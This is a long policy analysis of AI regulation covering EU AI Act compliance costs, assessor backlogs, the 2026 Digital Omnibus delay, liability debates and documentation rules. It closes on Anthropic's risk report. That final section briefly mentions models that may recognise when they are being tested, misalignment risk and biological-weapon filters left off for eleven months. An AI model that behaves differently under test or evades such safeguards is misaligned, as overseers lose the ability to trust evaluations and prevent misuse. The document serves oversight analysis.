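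*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), written by the study's researchers, disputes Mueller's €31 billion figure. Mueller had applied the compliance cost of a high-risk system to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. That assumption alone reduces the total to about €3 billion, and it falls further because many companies already meet some of the requirements. CEPS is right, and the €31 billion figure shouldn't be used for the act as written.

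However, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10% share in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. He argued that the definition of high-risk was too broad for such a low share, and wanted a substitute assessment. Doubling the share would double the total cost but not the cost per system.

Mueller's other figure, up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm, is better supported. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and it suspects that Mueller added the €330,000 and the €71,400. The Commission's figures put the value an average firm of this size produces at about €174,000 a year, so the set-up alone could cost nearly two years' output.

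The Commission left this cost out. Its staff said that most companies making AI already had such a system and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Tech Monitor carried a similar reply that a company starting from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case" because most were already subject to product safety law.

That description fits a medical device company reasonably well. It fits a 12-person firm selling CV-sorting software much less well, because no product safety law had required such a firm to have a quality management system before the AI Act. The Act requires one even under internal control. In 2025 the Commission proposed letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified version, which should lower the cost. A firm can also spread the cost over several products.

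Industry groups have since published higher figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, whose headline still uses Mueller's total, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association. That study put annual operating costs at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. Most providers of listed systems won't need an outside certificate, so the certification cost would be optional for them.

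| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, compliance | €6,000–7,000 per system | Data, documentation and user information, less what companies do anyway |
| Commission, outside assessment | €3,000–7,500 per system | One to two and a half days of document review |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000 once, then €71,400 a year | A quality management system built from nothing |
| Mueller | Up to €400,000 per firm | Apparently the same system, with a year of maintenance |
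| German AI Association | €300,000 a year | Certification and staff |

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives another range, €23,850 to €40,400 per system, for systems already under product safety and quality management rules. It attributes the range to the Commission but doesn't identify a particular Commission document. The range is also higher than the 2021 figures, which put compliance and outside assessment together at €9,000 to €14,500. Without a traceable source, it is unclear what the range includes, so it is a poor basis for a budget.

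### What missing standards add

Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission has since conceded that some costs could be higher than it first thought, mainly because of the lack of standards.

To estimate how much costs would rise without standards, the Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the act early. A fifth of respondents expected a rise of at least 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission settled on an average of 34% and concluded that postponing the high-risk rules until standards were ready would save €68 million to €204 million a year.

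The average seems to depend on how the Commission treated the missing answers. Taking 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the others gives:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.133 × 65) + (0.267 × 35) = 34

This counts everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among those who gave one, the average is about 57%. The survey drew only 44 responses, and the percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 companies answering this question. The direction is believable because a missing standard creates work, but the savings figure is little better than a guess.

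### Staff in public authorities

Internal control protects people only if an authority can check the providers' files later. In 2021 the Commission expected this to require 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state and 5 to 10 at EU level. For comparison, it said that data protection authorities in large member states usually had 150 to 250 staff, and Germany's had 700.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving supervision of some AI systems to its own AI Office. It calculated that if member states kept this work, they would need at least 117 technical staff, with teams of ten in ten countries and one person in each of the other 17. A single official can't be an expert in language models, online platforms and discrimination law, so pooling the work makes sense.

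The AI Office would need 53 extra posts, 50 of them for enforcement. The Commission expected the office to supervise at least 230 AI systems, up to 100 more inside large platforms and hundreds of smaller ones. If those 50 people each worked 200 days a year and spent no time on the smaller systems, they would have about 30 days for each of the 330 larger ones. That is enough to examine some of them closely, but not to test them all every year. The office's 36-person evaluation unit handles frontier models separately.

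New posts may be hard to fill with suitable people. Member states told the Commission that they were short of money and staff and had to compete with private companies for the same skills. The Commission put the cost of a national official at about €30 an hour, while BSI's audit rate works out at about €300. That rate also has to cover offices, insurance and administration, so the gap in salaries is much smaller, but an authority paying public-sector wages will still struggle to keep experienced auditors.

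### What happened with medical devices

The EU has tried to introduce stricter checks with too few assessors. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, raised the requirements for devices and obliged every assessor, or "notified body", to apply for a new designation. Legislators postponed the start by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Even then, only about 20 bodies were ready, and the number had reached just 36 by the beginning of 2023.

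Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire by May 2024. The Commission reported in January 2023 that manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022 and notified bodies had issued 1,990 new certificates. At that pace, the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months.

In March 2023 legislators extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for most others, so a law adopted in 2017 will have taken more than 11 years to apply in full.

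The assessors were only part of the cause. Many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files, and some applications from 2022 were too recent for assessors to have finished reviewing. But the system was clearly too small, since it was expected to issue 7,000 certificates when 23,000 were about to expire.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem. Most listed uses go through internal control, so they won't join the queue. Systems already on the market can stay there until their design changes significantly, so thousands of approvals won't expire on the same day. But these features reduce the number of assessments mainly by leaving systems unassessed.

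AI is harder to assess in other respects. The device assessors had decades of experience and needed to learn new rules, whereas many AI assessors will be new to both the rules and the work. Software also changes more often than a hip implant, so it has to be reassessed more often.

The precedent applies most directly to AI inside medical devices, because the same notified bodies will assess it. The AI Act's rules for these products start on 2 August 2028, between the two extended device deadlines. The bodies will have to take on the AI requirements while they finish years of delayed device certificates, so the bottleneck that Team-NB predicted is quite likely.

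### An illustration of assessor capacity

A simple calculation, using invented round numbers, shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose 5,000 AI systems need an outside assessment, each takes 60 days of an assessor's time, and 300 assessors work 200 days a year:

- Work: 5,000 × 60 = 300,000 days
- Capacity: 300 × 200 = 60,000 days a year
- First round: 300,000 ÷ 60,000 = 5 years

The figure of 5,000 is plausible for a regime that has outsiders assess most high-risk systems. The Commission estimated in 2025 that up to about 7,400 EU companies might provide a high-risk system. It assumed, rather than measured, that a third of the companies using AI also develop it and that a tenth of those developers build something high-risk.

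The five-year estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no system changes after its assessment. If a quarter of the 5,000 systems need a full reassessment each year, that alone takes 1,250 × 60 = 75,000 days, more than the 60,000 the assessors have, so the backlog never clears. If the assessors always do reassessments first, the number of systems with an up-to-date assessment rises more and more slowly and levels off at 4,000. At that point, 1,000 reassessments a year take all the assessors' time, and the other 1,000 systems are still waiting for their first assessment.

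Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives very different results:

| Change | First round if no system changes | When all systems are up to date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | Never |
| 600 assessors instead of 300 | 2.5 years | In the 4th year |
| 30 days per assessment instead of 60 | 2.5 years | In the 4th year |
| 2,500 systems instead of 5,000 | 2.5 years | In the 4th year |
| An eighth of systems reassessed each year instead of a quarter | 5 years | In the 8th year |
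| Reassessments of 15 days instead of 60 | 5 years | In the 6th year |
| 30 days per assessment and 15 per reassessment | 2.5 years | In the 3rd year |

Doubling the number of assessors, halving the days each assessment takes and halving the number of systems all have the same effect on the queue, but they aren't equally easy. Training 300 more assessors would take years. Removing 2,500 systems is quick but leaves those systems unchecked. Shortening the assessment is the most promising change, because it speeds up the first round and every reassessment after it. Finished standards, common file formats and automated tests would help shorten it.

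Shorter reassessments are also useful. If a provider has changed only the training data, the assessor can repeat the tests that depend on the data and leave the rest of the file unchanged. This works only if the first assessment clearly recorded which evidence supports which conclusion.

The Commission assumed in 2021 that document review would take one to two and a half days per system. At that rate, the same 300 assessors could review all 5,000 systems in about one to two and a half months. How feasible outside assessment looks therefore depends mostly on what the assessor has to do. Sixty days may be too many for a simple scoring model, but the work should not be cut to two days, which leaves almost no time to run any tests.

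The calculation also treats assessors as interchangeable, but a specialist in medical images can't take over a backlog of credit-scoring systems. Some providers would therefore wait much longer than others even if total capacity were sufficient.

### Who could pay

At BSI's audit rate, a 60-day assessment would cost €143,400, or 84% of the Commission's assumed cost of building an average system. Many small firms could not afford that, but the industry as a whole could afford 300 assessors working all year. They would cost about €143 million, roughly 0.2% of the higher forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025.

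An outside assessment before release would cost the largest developers little relative to what they spend on a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest requirements then under discussion at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a large general-purpose model. That estimate covers duties on developers rather than an outside assessment, but it suggests that they could afford one. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that compliance costs and potential fines could deter American investment in AI. The largest developers would probably worry more about a delayed release or a fine than about the assessor's fee.

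None of these estimates subtracts the harm a check might prevent. The Commission's 2021 analysis mentioned a British case in which speech recognition software, meant to detect cheating in English exams, reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. A €143,400 assessment would have cost about €20 per person. The comparison is fair only if the assessment would have caught the fault, which is a good reason to pay for tests instead of a quick review of the file.

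Fees can fund much of the work. Notified bodies already charge the providers they assess, and under the act they must consider the interests of smaller firms when setting prices. A common fund would be more reliable. Providers could pay into it according to their revenue, so that large developers subsidised small ones, and it could pay assessors a fixed rate, as in the Gujarat experiment.

Assessment fees don't pay for the public authorities that check providers under internal control, because those providers never buy an assessment. A charge for registering high-risk systems could cover some of that cost. Neither source will raise much money before the high-risk rules apply, but assessors need training before then. Governments would have to pay for that training, starting in early 2027 to give new assessors even 18 months of preparation before the rules for AI in products begin.

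## Winning political agreement

Training assessors from early 2027 would mean spending public money on rules that lawmakers have already postponed once. Governments will keep paying only if they agree to require checks before release, and agree on who pays for them and which body can block a release. AI companies sell worldwide, so each government also wants some assurance that others will follow.

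*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI policy experts in mid-2024. In one round, 80% (about 16 people) said the EU should not continue to rely on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent in that round came from industry. The question listed conformity assessments as an example of self-regulation, so the answers don't show how many wanted outside inspectors. On international agreement, 86% wanted strong global institutions by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely.

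When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it decided who checks AI systems, who pays and who may refuse. It reopened some of those decisions less than 18 months later.

### The Commission asks for more time

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the EU to pause the act's main obligations for two years. The Commission refused at first, but on 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies the delay on the grounds that governments had been slow to appoint authorities and assessment bodies, and that companies still lacked standards, guidance and compliance tools.

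The Commission had received more than 1,200 responses to its consultations and estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no "policy options that could meaningfully be tested". That is hard to accept, because it could at least have compared postponing all the high-risk rules with postponing only those that depend most on standards. Companies can keep logs and write instructions for their customers before a standards committee has defined accuracy.

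The Commission also expected no change in the act's effect on fundamental rights, since the proposal left the act's scope and requirements alone. But until the requirements apply, they can't help people such as rejected job applicants.

Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules that were barely a year old. *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, defended the proposal as "calibration, not capitulation". It argued mainly that strict enforcement would not have started in August 2026 anyway, because authorities still had to hire and train people. This is probably true, but companies often start complying before a rule is enforced, and a postponement also removes the pressure to do so.

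Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the member states' delays a bigger factor in the postponement than the missing standards, which got most of the blame. Caroli points out that the act can apply without standards but not without national authorities. The same governments sit in the Council, which had to approve the postponement, so they were voting on extra time for themselves.

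The Commission originally wanted the start dates of the AI Act's high-risk rules to depend on when standards were ready. Once it decided that enough standards or other tools were available, the rules would have started six months later for listed uses and a year later for AI in products, as CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains. Without that decision, they would have started in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Parliament's legal affairs committee put legal certainty ahead of flexibility, according to VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time*, and the final law has fixed dates. Companies can plan for these more easily, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready, and a government that misses its deadlines again faces no new penalty.

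### The negotiations of spring 2026

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to the legal news site Conventus Law. By then all three institutions agreed on the new dates, and the remaining talks looked easy.

Talks on changes to the EU's AI Act collapsed on 28 April after 12 hours, as The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) reported. The dispute concerned AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals. Some negotiators wanted to exempt these products from the act's direct requirements, which would leave manufacturers with only one set of rules to follow. But an assessor who applied only the product laws might have no grounds to refuse a product because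 of biased data or unpredictable behaviour.

IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* warned that, without a new law, the rules for listed uses would apply from 2 August 2026. Hardly any standards or assessors were ready. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after another nine hours of talks. They moved only the machinery rules out of the act's direct coverage, though the Commission can waive overlapping requirements for the other product laws still covered.

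Parliament also got the ban it wanted on "nudification" apps. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

On 16 June, Parliament approved the compromise. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), two right-wing groups had tabled 14 further amendments, but members could vote on them only if they first passed a procedural motion, and none was adopted. The act is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

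The final text differs from the Commission's proposal in several ways:

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Movable, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of listed systems that providers consider exempt | Abolished | Kept, with fewer details |
| Duty to teach staff about AI | Moved from companies to governments and the Commission | Companies must support learning but need not guarantee any level |
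| Definition of "safety component" | Unchanged | Narrowed |
| Machinery | Stays directly under the act | Moves to its own safety law |
| New bans | None | Non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |

The law also strengthened the Commission's AI Office. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect a company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If it finds a violation, it can recover the full cost of its work on the case from the company. This settles part of the argument about who pays, although the office still needs a budget to investigate before it can recover any costs.

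### More time or weaker protection

Critics attacked the result from opposite directions. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Companies without a standard in August 2026 may still not have one in December 2027. Raposo considers the act too demanding and thinks its problems lie in its design. The standards are supposed to work across sectors as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may mean little in another. Few assessment bodies are competent under several product laws.

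Most of this is right. The single application for assessment bodies saves paperwork, but it doesn't create more experts. Raposo's complaint about the compute threshold for general-purpose models is weaker. Raposo objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it, but hardly anyone else trains models large enough to need to know.

Critics on the other side say the Omnibus sacrificed protection. While the package was still a draft, the business technology magazine Verdict warned that delay could put market speed ahead of rights and fragment enforcement. The European Union's final text lends this complaint considerable support, because the postponement gave providers of listed systems another 16 months to launch products under the exemption for systems already on the market. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 and leaves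 its design unchanged could sell it for years without an assessment.

Some smaller changes have a similar effect. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of something like radio interference, the AI inside it no longer counts as high-risk on that basis. Equality bodies and other rights authorities keep any powers they have under other laws, but they must now request a provider's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which will be slow wherever that authority is barely set up.

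The EU's data protection authorities had some success. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they worried that the AI Office's new powers could interfere with independent supervision of the EU's own institutions. The final law leaves those institutions under the European Data Protection Supervisor.

Both complaints are right, because the Omnibus weakened protection, at least until December 2027, and left the hardest problems unsolved. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, suggests judging it by how Brussels uses the extra time. A fair test would be whether every country has working authorities by mid-2027 and whether the standards on accuracy and data are finished. If not, the companies that prepared will have good reason to expect another postponement.

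### India's permission rule lasted two weeks

India tried a much quicker route. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory followed a political row over an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

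The ministry had not created a test, appointed an examiner or set a deadline for decisions. It also didn't define "unreliable", a word that arguably fits every language model. Start-up founders protested, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a licensing requirement. Within days, the junior minister responsible said the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and kept the request to label unreliable output.

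India had announced a power to refuse before it had any of the other parts of a regime. Companies couldn't know how to pass, so even those willing to submit a model had reason to object. The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 instead relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and described a separate AI law as unnecessary at that stage.

### The case for approval before release

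People who want AI systems approved before release argue first that some harms can't be repaired afterwards. Compensation doesn't bring back a patient who has died, and a company can't recall a model once anyone can download it. The developer also knows more about the system than its customers do and earns money by releasing it early, so supporters of approval want someone without that financial interest to decide. Societies accept this reasoning for medicines, and some of the experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues wanted similarly high standards for AI.

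Waiting has its own risk. One expert in the survey warned that the market may settle into an unsafe state where intervening is even harder. Ojanen and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to control.

The dilemma also works against early checks, because assessors have the least information before release. This problem is severe for frontier models. On 29 November 2026, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work for more capable systems.

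An examiner who had to certify that a frontier model is safe would therefore have to refuse every model. Some supporters would accept that, because they think developers should stop until they can prove safety. Others could ask for a narrower approval, in which the examiner checks whether the model helps with cyberattacks, whether its safeguards survive a determined attempt to break them, and whether the developer can shut it down. An examiner can at least investigate these questions, and would have good reason to refuse a model that did badly on any of them.

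The objection is much weaker for ordinary high-risk systems. An assessor can measure how often recruitment software rejects qualified applicants from different groups, and the provider can fix the software before it wrongly rejects a real applicant.

### The case for liability and enforcement after harm

Supporters of liability think regulators are bad at predicting harm. A liability rule makes companies pay for the damage they cause, so they have a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including ones no official has thought of. Harmless products reach customers without delay. Nobody has to decide in advance what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for every product, because a court looks at what happened in one case.

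The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well if companies know more about the risks than regulators do, but badly if the company can't pay for the damage or victims are unlikely to sue. Liability also usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a start-up worth €5 million sells software with a 1% chance of causing €100 million of harm. The expected harm is €1 million:

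0.01 × €100 million = €1 million

But the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is much smaller:

0.01 × €5 million = €50,000

A €200,000 repair that removes the risk would be an excellent investment for society but a poor one for the company. A large firm could pay the damages, but it too will expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm if just one victim in ten finds out what happened and sues.

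Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to the first problem. It would help, but insurers would want to examine risky software before covering it, so there would still be a check before release, with insurance companies deciding who passes. Insurance also does nothing for victims who never discover the harm.

European law covers some kinds of harm better than others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers injuries, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover the loss to someone who misses out on a job because of software. That person would have to rely on discrimination law, and would first have to suspect that the software was the cause. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

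Liability is still valuable alongside checks, because no assessor catches everything. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision, already combine the two. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined but remains liable for any harm. Raposo thinks this gives companies too little reason to volunteer. That may be true, but removing liability would make people harmed in an official experiment bear the loss themselves.

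### Who can afford a licence

Another group of critics accepts that AI is risky but expects licensing to help the companies that create most of the risk. A firm with a hundred lawyers can treat an assessment as routine, while a firm of 12 people may have to stop development to prepare for one. Large firms can also send staff to the committees that write the standards. After a few years, the requirements may describe how the largest companies already work, and new competitors will have to copy them. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues shared the concern about concentration of power, which 55% chose as a main risk of AI to democratic societies, more than chose any other risk.

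This is the best argument against putting every AI system through the same procedure. A regime can reduce the problem by scaling fees to revenue and by requiring a state examination only for models that are very expensive to train. The EU has reduced it somewhat by simplifying paperwork for small firms, and the Omnibus extends some of that relief to slightly larger ones.

Vague rules also favour large firms. Raposo argues that uncertainty helps those with "enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it", and The Good Lobby agrees that the largest companies absorb compliance costs most easily. A small company can more easily follow a published test with a clear pass mark than hire a law firm to argue about what "sufficiently representative" means. Finishing the standards would therefore probably help small firms more than another postponement would, as long as the tests are affordable.

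### The fear of falling behind

Governments worry most about falling behind other countries. If American developers wait for a review and Chinese ones don't, the argument goes, the United States could lose its lead in a technology that matters for its economy and armed forces, and with it some influence over how anyone uses AI. European companies similarly argue that investment will go wherever a product can launch soonest.

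The AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so an American provider of recruitment software faces the same assessment as a German one. For most products, the fear that the rules will put European firms at a disadvantage is therefore exaggerated, though these firms may still lose time and money compared with rivals that sell only outside the EU. In the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 19% of the experts thought it likely that the EU's approach would hinder innovation and drive away companies, investors and skilled workers. Only two of the 22 people in that round worked in industry, so this is weak evidence about what companies will do.

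The fear is more reasonable for frontier models, where a few months may matter. But China also requires its developers to pass a review before they open a chatbot to the public, so an American check wouldn't be a unilateral sacrifice. The Chinese review mainly controls content, however, so Washington can't rely on it to rule out a Chinese model that could attack computer networks. Even if both governments preferred careful releases, they could still rush if neither could see what the other was doing. Solving that would require an agreement that lets each side confirm the other's checks.

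### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

The American government wants access to new models without a general law. The review period in its June order was already much shorter than in an earlier draft, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. In July, officials were negotiating voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and clarify who gets access at home and abroad.

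President Trump's statements about AI have shifted. On 14 September, he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Mandatory approval before release therefore has little chance under this administration, though officials may keep delaying individual models.

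Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems that show listed warning signs, and would pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said he was aiming for a narrower ban in the next Congress, on AI that builds better AI. A ban needs technical checks as much as a licence does, to establish whether a system falls under it.

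On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that developers could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Checking safeguards at each step up in capability is a sound idea because it would cover models that a company keeps for internal use. But someone outside the laboratories would still need to judge the safeguards and block laboratories whose safeguards fall short.

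Britain is trying for an international agreement. On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) explains. Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
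- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail comes closest to verification before release, but it doesn't specify when the experts check or what happens if they are dissatisfied. Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations and asked companies to cooperate. The institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This makes its access to new models very important, but that access still depends on the companies' consent, an arrangement that failed in September.

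Parliament has pressed for stronger oversight at home, but the government wants international agreement before it introduces a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting delays a step Britain could take alone, which is to give the institute a legal right to examine models sold in the country. Britain would then have a working example to show the G20.

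The compact needs both the United States and China, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House. An agreement on reporting incidents and sharing test methods looks possible, because neither government would have to let outsiders block a release. A shared power to block releases does not look possible for now. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These should show whether Britain intends to ask for a right of access or only for more cooperation.

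## Using documentation and impact assessments in the meantime

Before governments agree on who may block an AI system's release, they can require companies and public bodies to write down what the system does. The developer writes the documentation, which covers the system's design, data, tests and known faults. The organisation that plans to use the system usually does the impact assessment, which covers the people the system may affect, how badly it may affect them and what the organisation will do about it.

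### Why advisers put the writing first

Documentation and impact assessments don't need an accredited assessor or a finished standard. A company can record which data it trained on before a committee agrees on what "sufficiently representative" means. Some records also can't be made later. If a developer doesn't note in 2026 which photographs it removed from a training set, an assessor in 2028 will struggle to find out.

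In its briefing *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, advised negotiators on the AI Act that the first step should be to give regulators information about large models before release. Developers would notify an authority when they began a large training run and disclose its computing power and the results of capability tests. Civil aviation and the life sciences already have similar duties. The institute didn't think disclosure was enough and also wanted outside assessment of these models before release, because it considered self-assessment consistently lower in quality.

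In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. An expert group he then commissioned reported in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify", and its main recommendations included public disclosure and incident reporting. SB 53, the law that followed, requires developers to publish a lot about their safety work but doesn't require an audit.

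In the EU, the idea of assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights is older than the AI Act. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union’s AI Act*, traces it to a group of 52 experts convened by the European Commission, about half of them from industry. In April 2019 the group included such an assessment in voluntary ethics guidelines, and by June it was asking the Commission to consider making the assessment a legal duty for companies.

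The interim measures also help providers prepare for the later checks. A notified body will start from the technical documentation that Annex IV of the act requires, and a provider that has kept proper records since 2026 will already have much of it.

### What the largest developers must write

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies.

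Under the code's transparency chapter, a developer fills in a model documentation form. It covers the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, the source of its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. Companies that build products on the model receive part of this information, and the AI Office and national authorities can request the rest. The public doesn't get the form, although the act separately requires a public summary of the training data.

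Developers of models with systemic risk also write a safety framework and a report on each model. The report must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer explains how it tested the model, what protections it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The office doesn't have to approve the report, so a developer can release a model while officials are still reviewing the report.

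California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. In addition, they must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the EU's high-risk rules mostly don't cover.

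New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

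| Rules | Who reads the documents | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The public, with some summaries only for the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and the new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

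The American fines are small for companies with revenue in the billions. Under California's SB 53, a developer is also not liable for a false statement that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. This is fair to honest engineers, but the state has to prove more than a mistake. It would normally need somebody inside the company to come forward, since the law doesn't assign an inspector to compare the published framework with what the company does. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers, and without that protection its ban on false statements would be very hard to enforce.

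### Public registers

A register serves people who would never read a safety report. For example, a benefits claimant may only want to know whether software played a part in the decision and where to complain. Registers also let outsiders count what is missing.

Britain has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found 33 records. Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems. The governments count different things, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 33 is implausibly low for a central government the size of Britain's.

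Registration in the EU's database for high-risk systems will be legally required once the rules apply. Legislators were right to keep the entries for systems that are on the high-risk list but that their providers consider exempt, because an authority checking whether those exemptions are valid needs to know that the systems exist.

### What outside readers found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are among the most detailed documents an AI developer has published about its own models, so they are a good test of what documentation can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, divides the company's case into eight claims, so critics can challenge each one separately. The company also lists weaknesses in its case, such as the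 possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that he initially doubted the value of risk reports but changed his mind after reading Anthropic's. The 186-page report was a chore to read, but it contained alarming information that Anthropic hadn't been obliged to disclose.

Anthropic runs classifiers, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Most alarmingly, these filters were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases too weakly to stop even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

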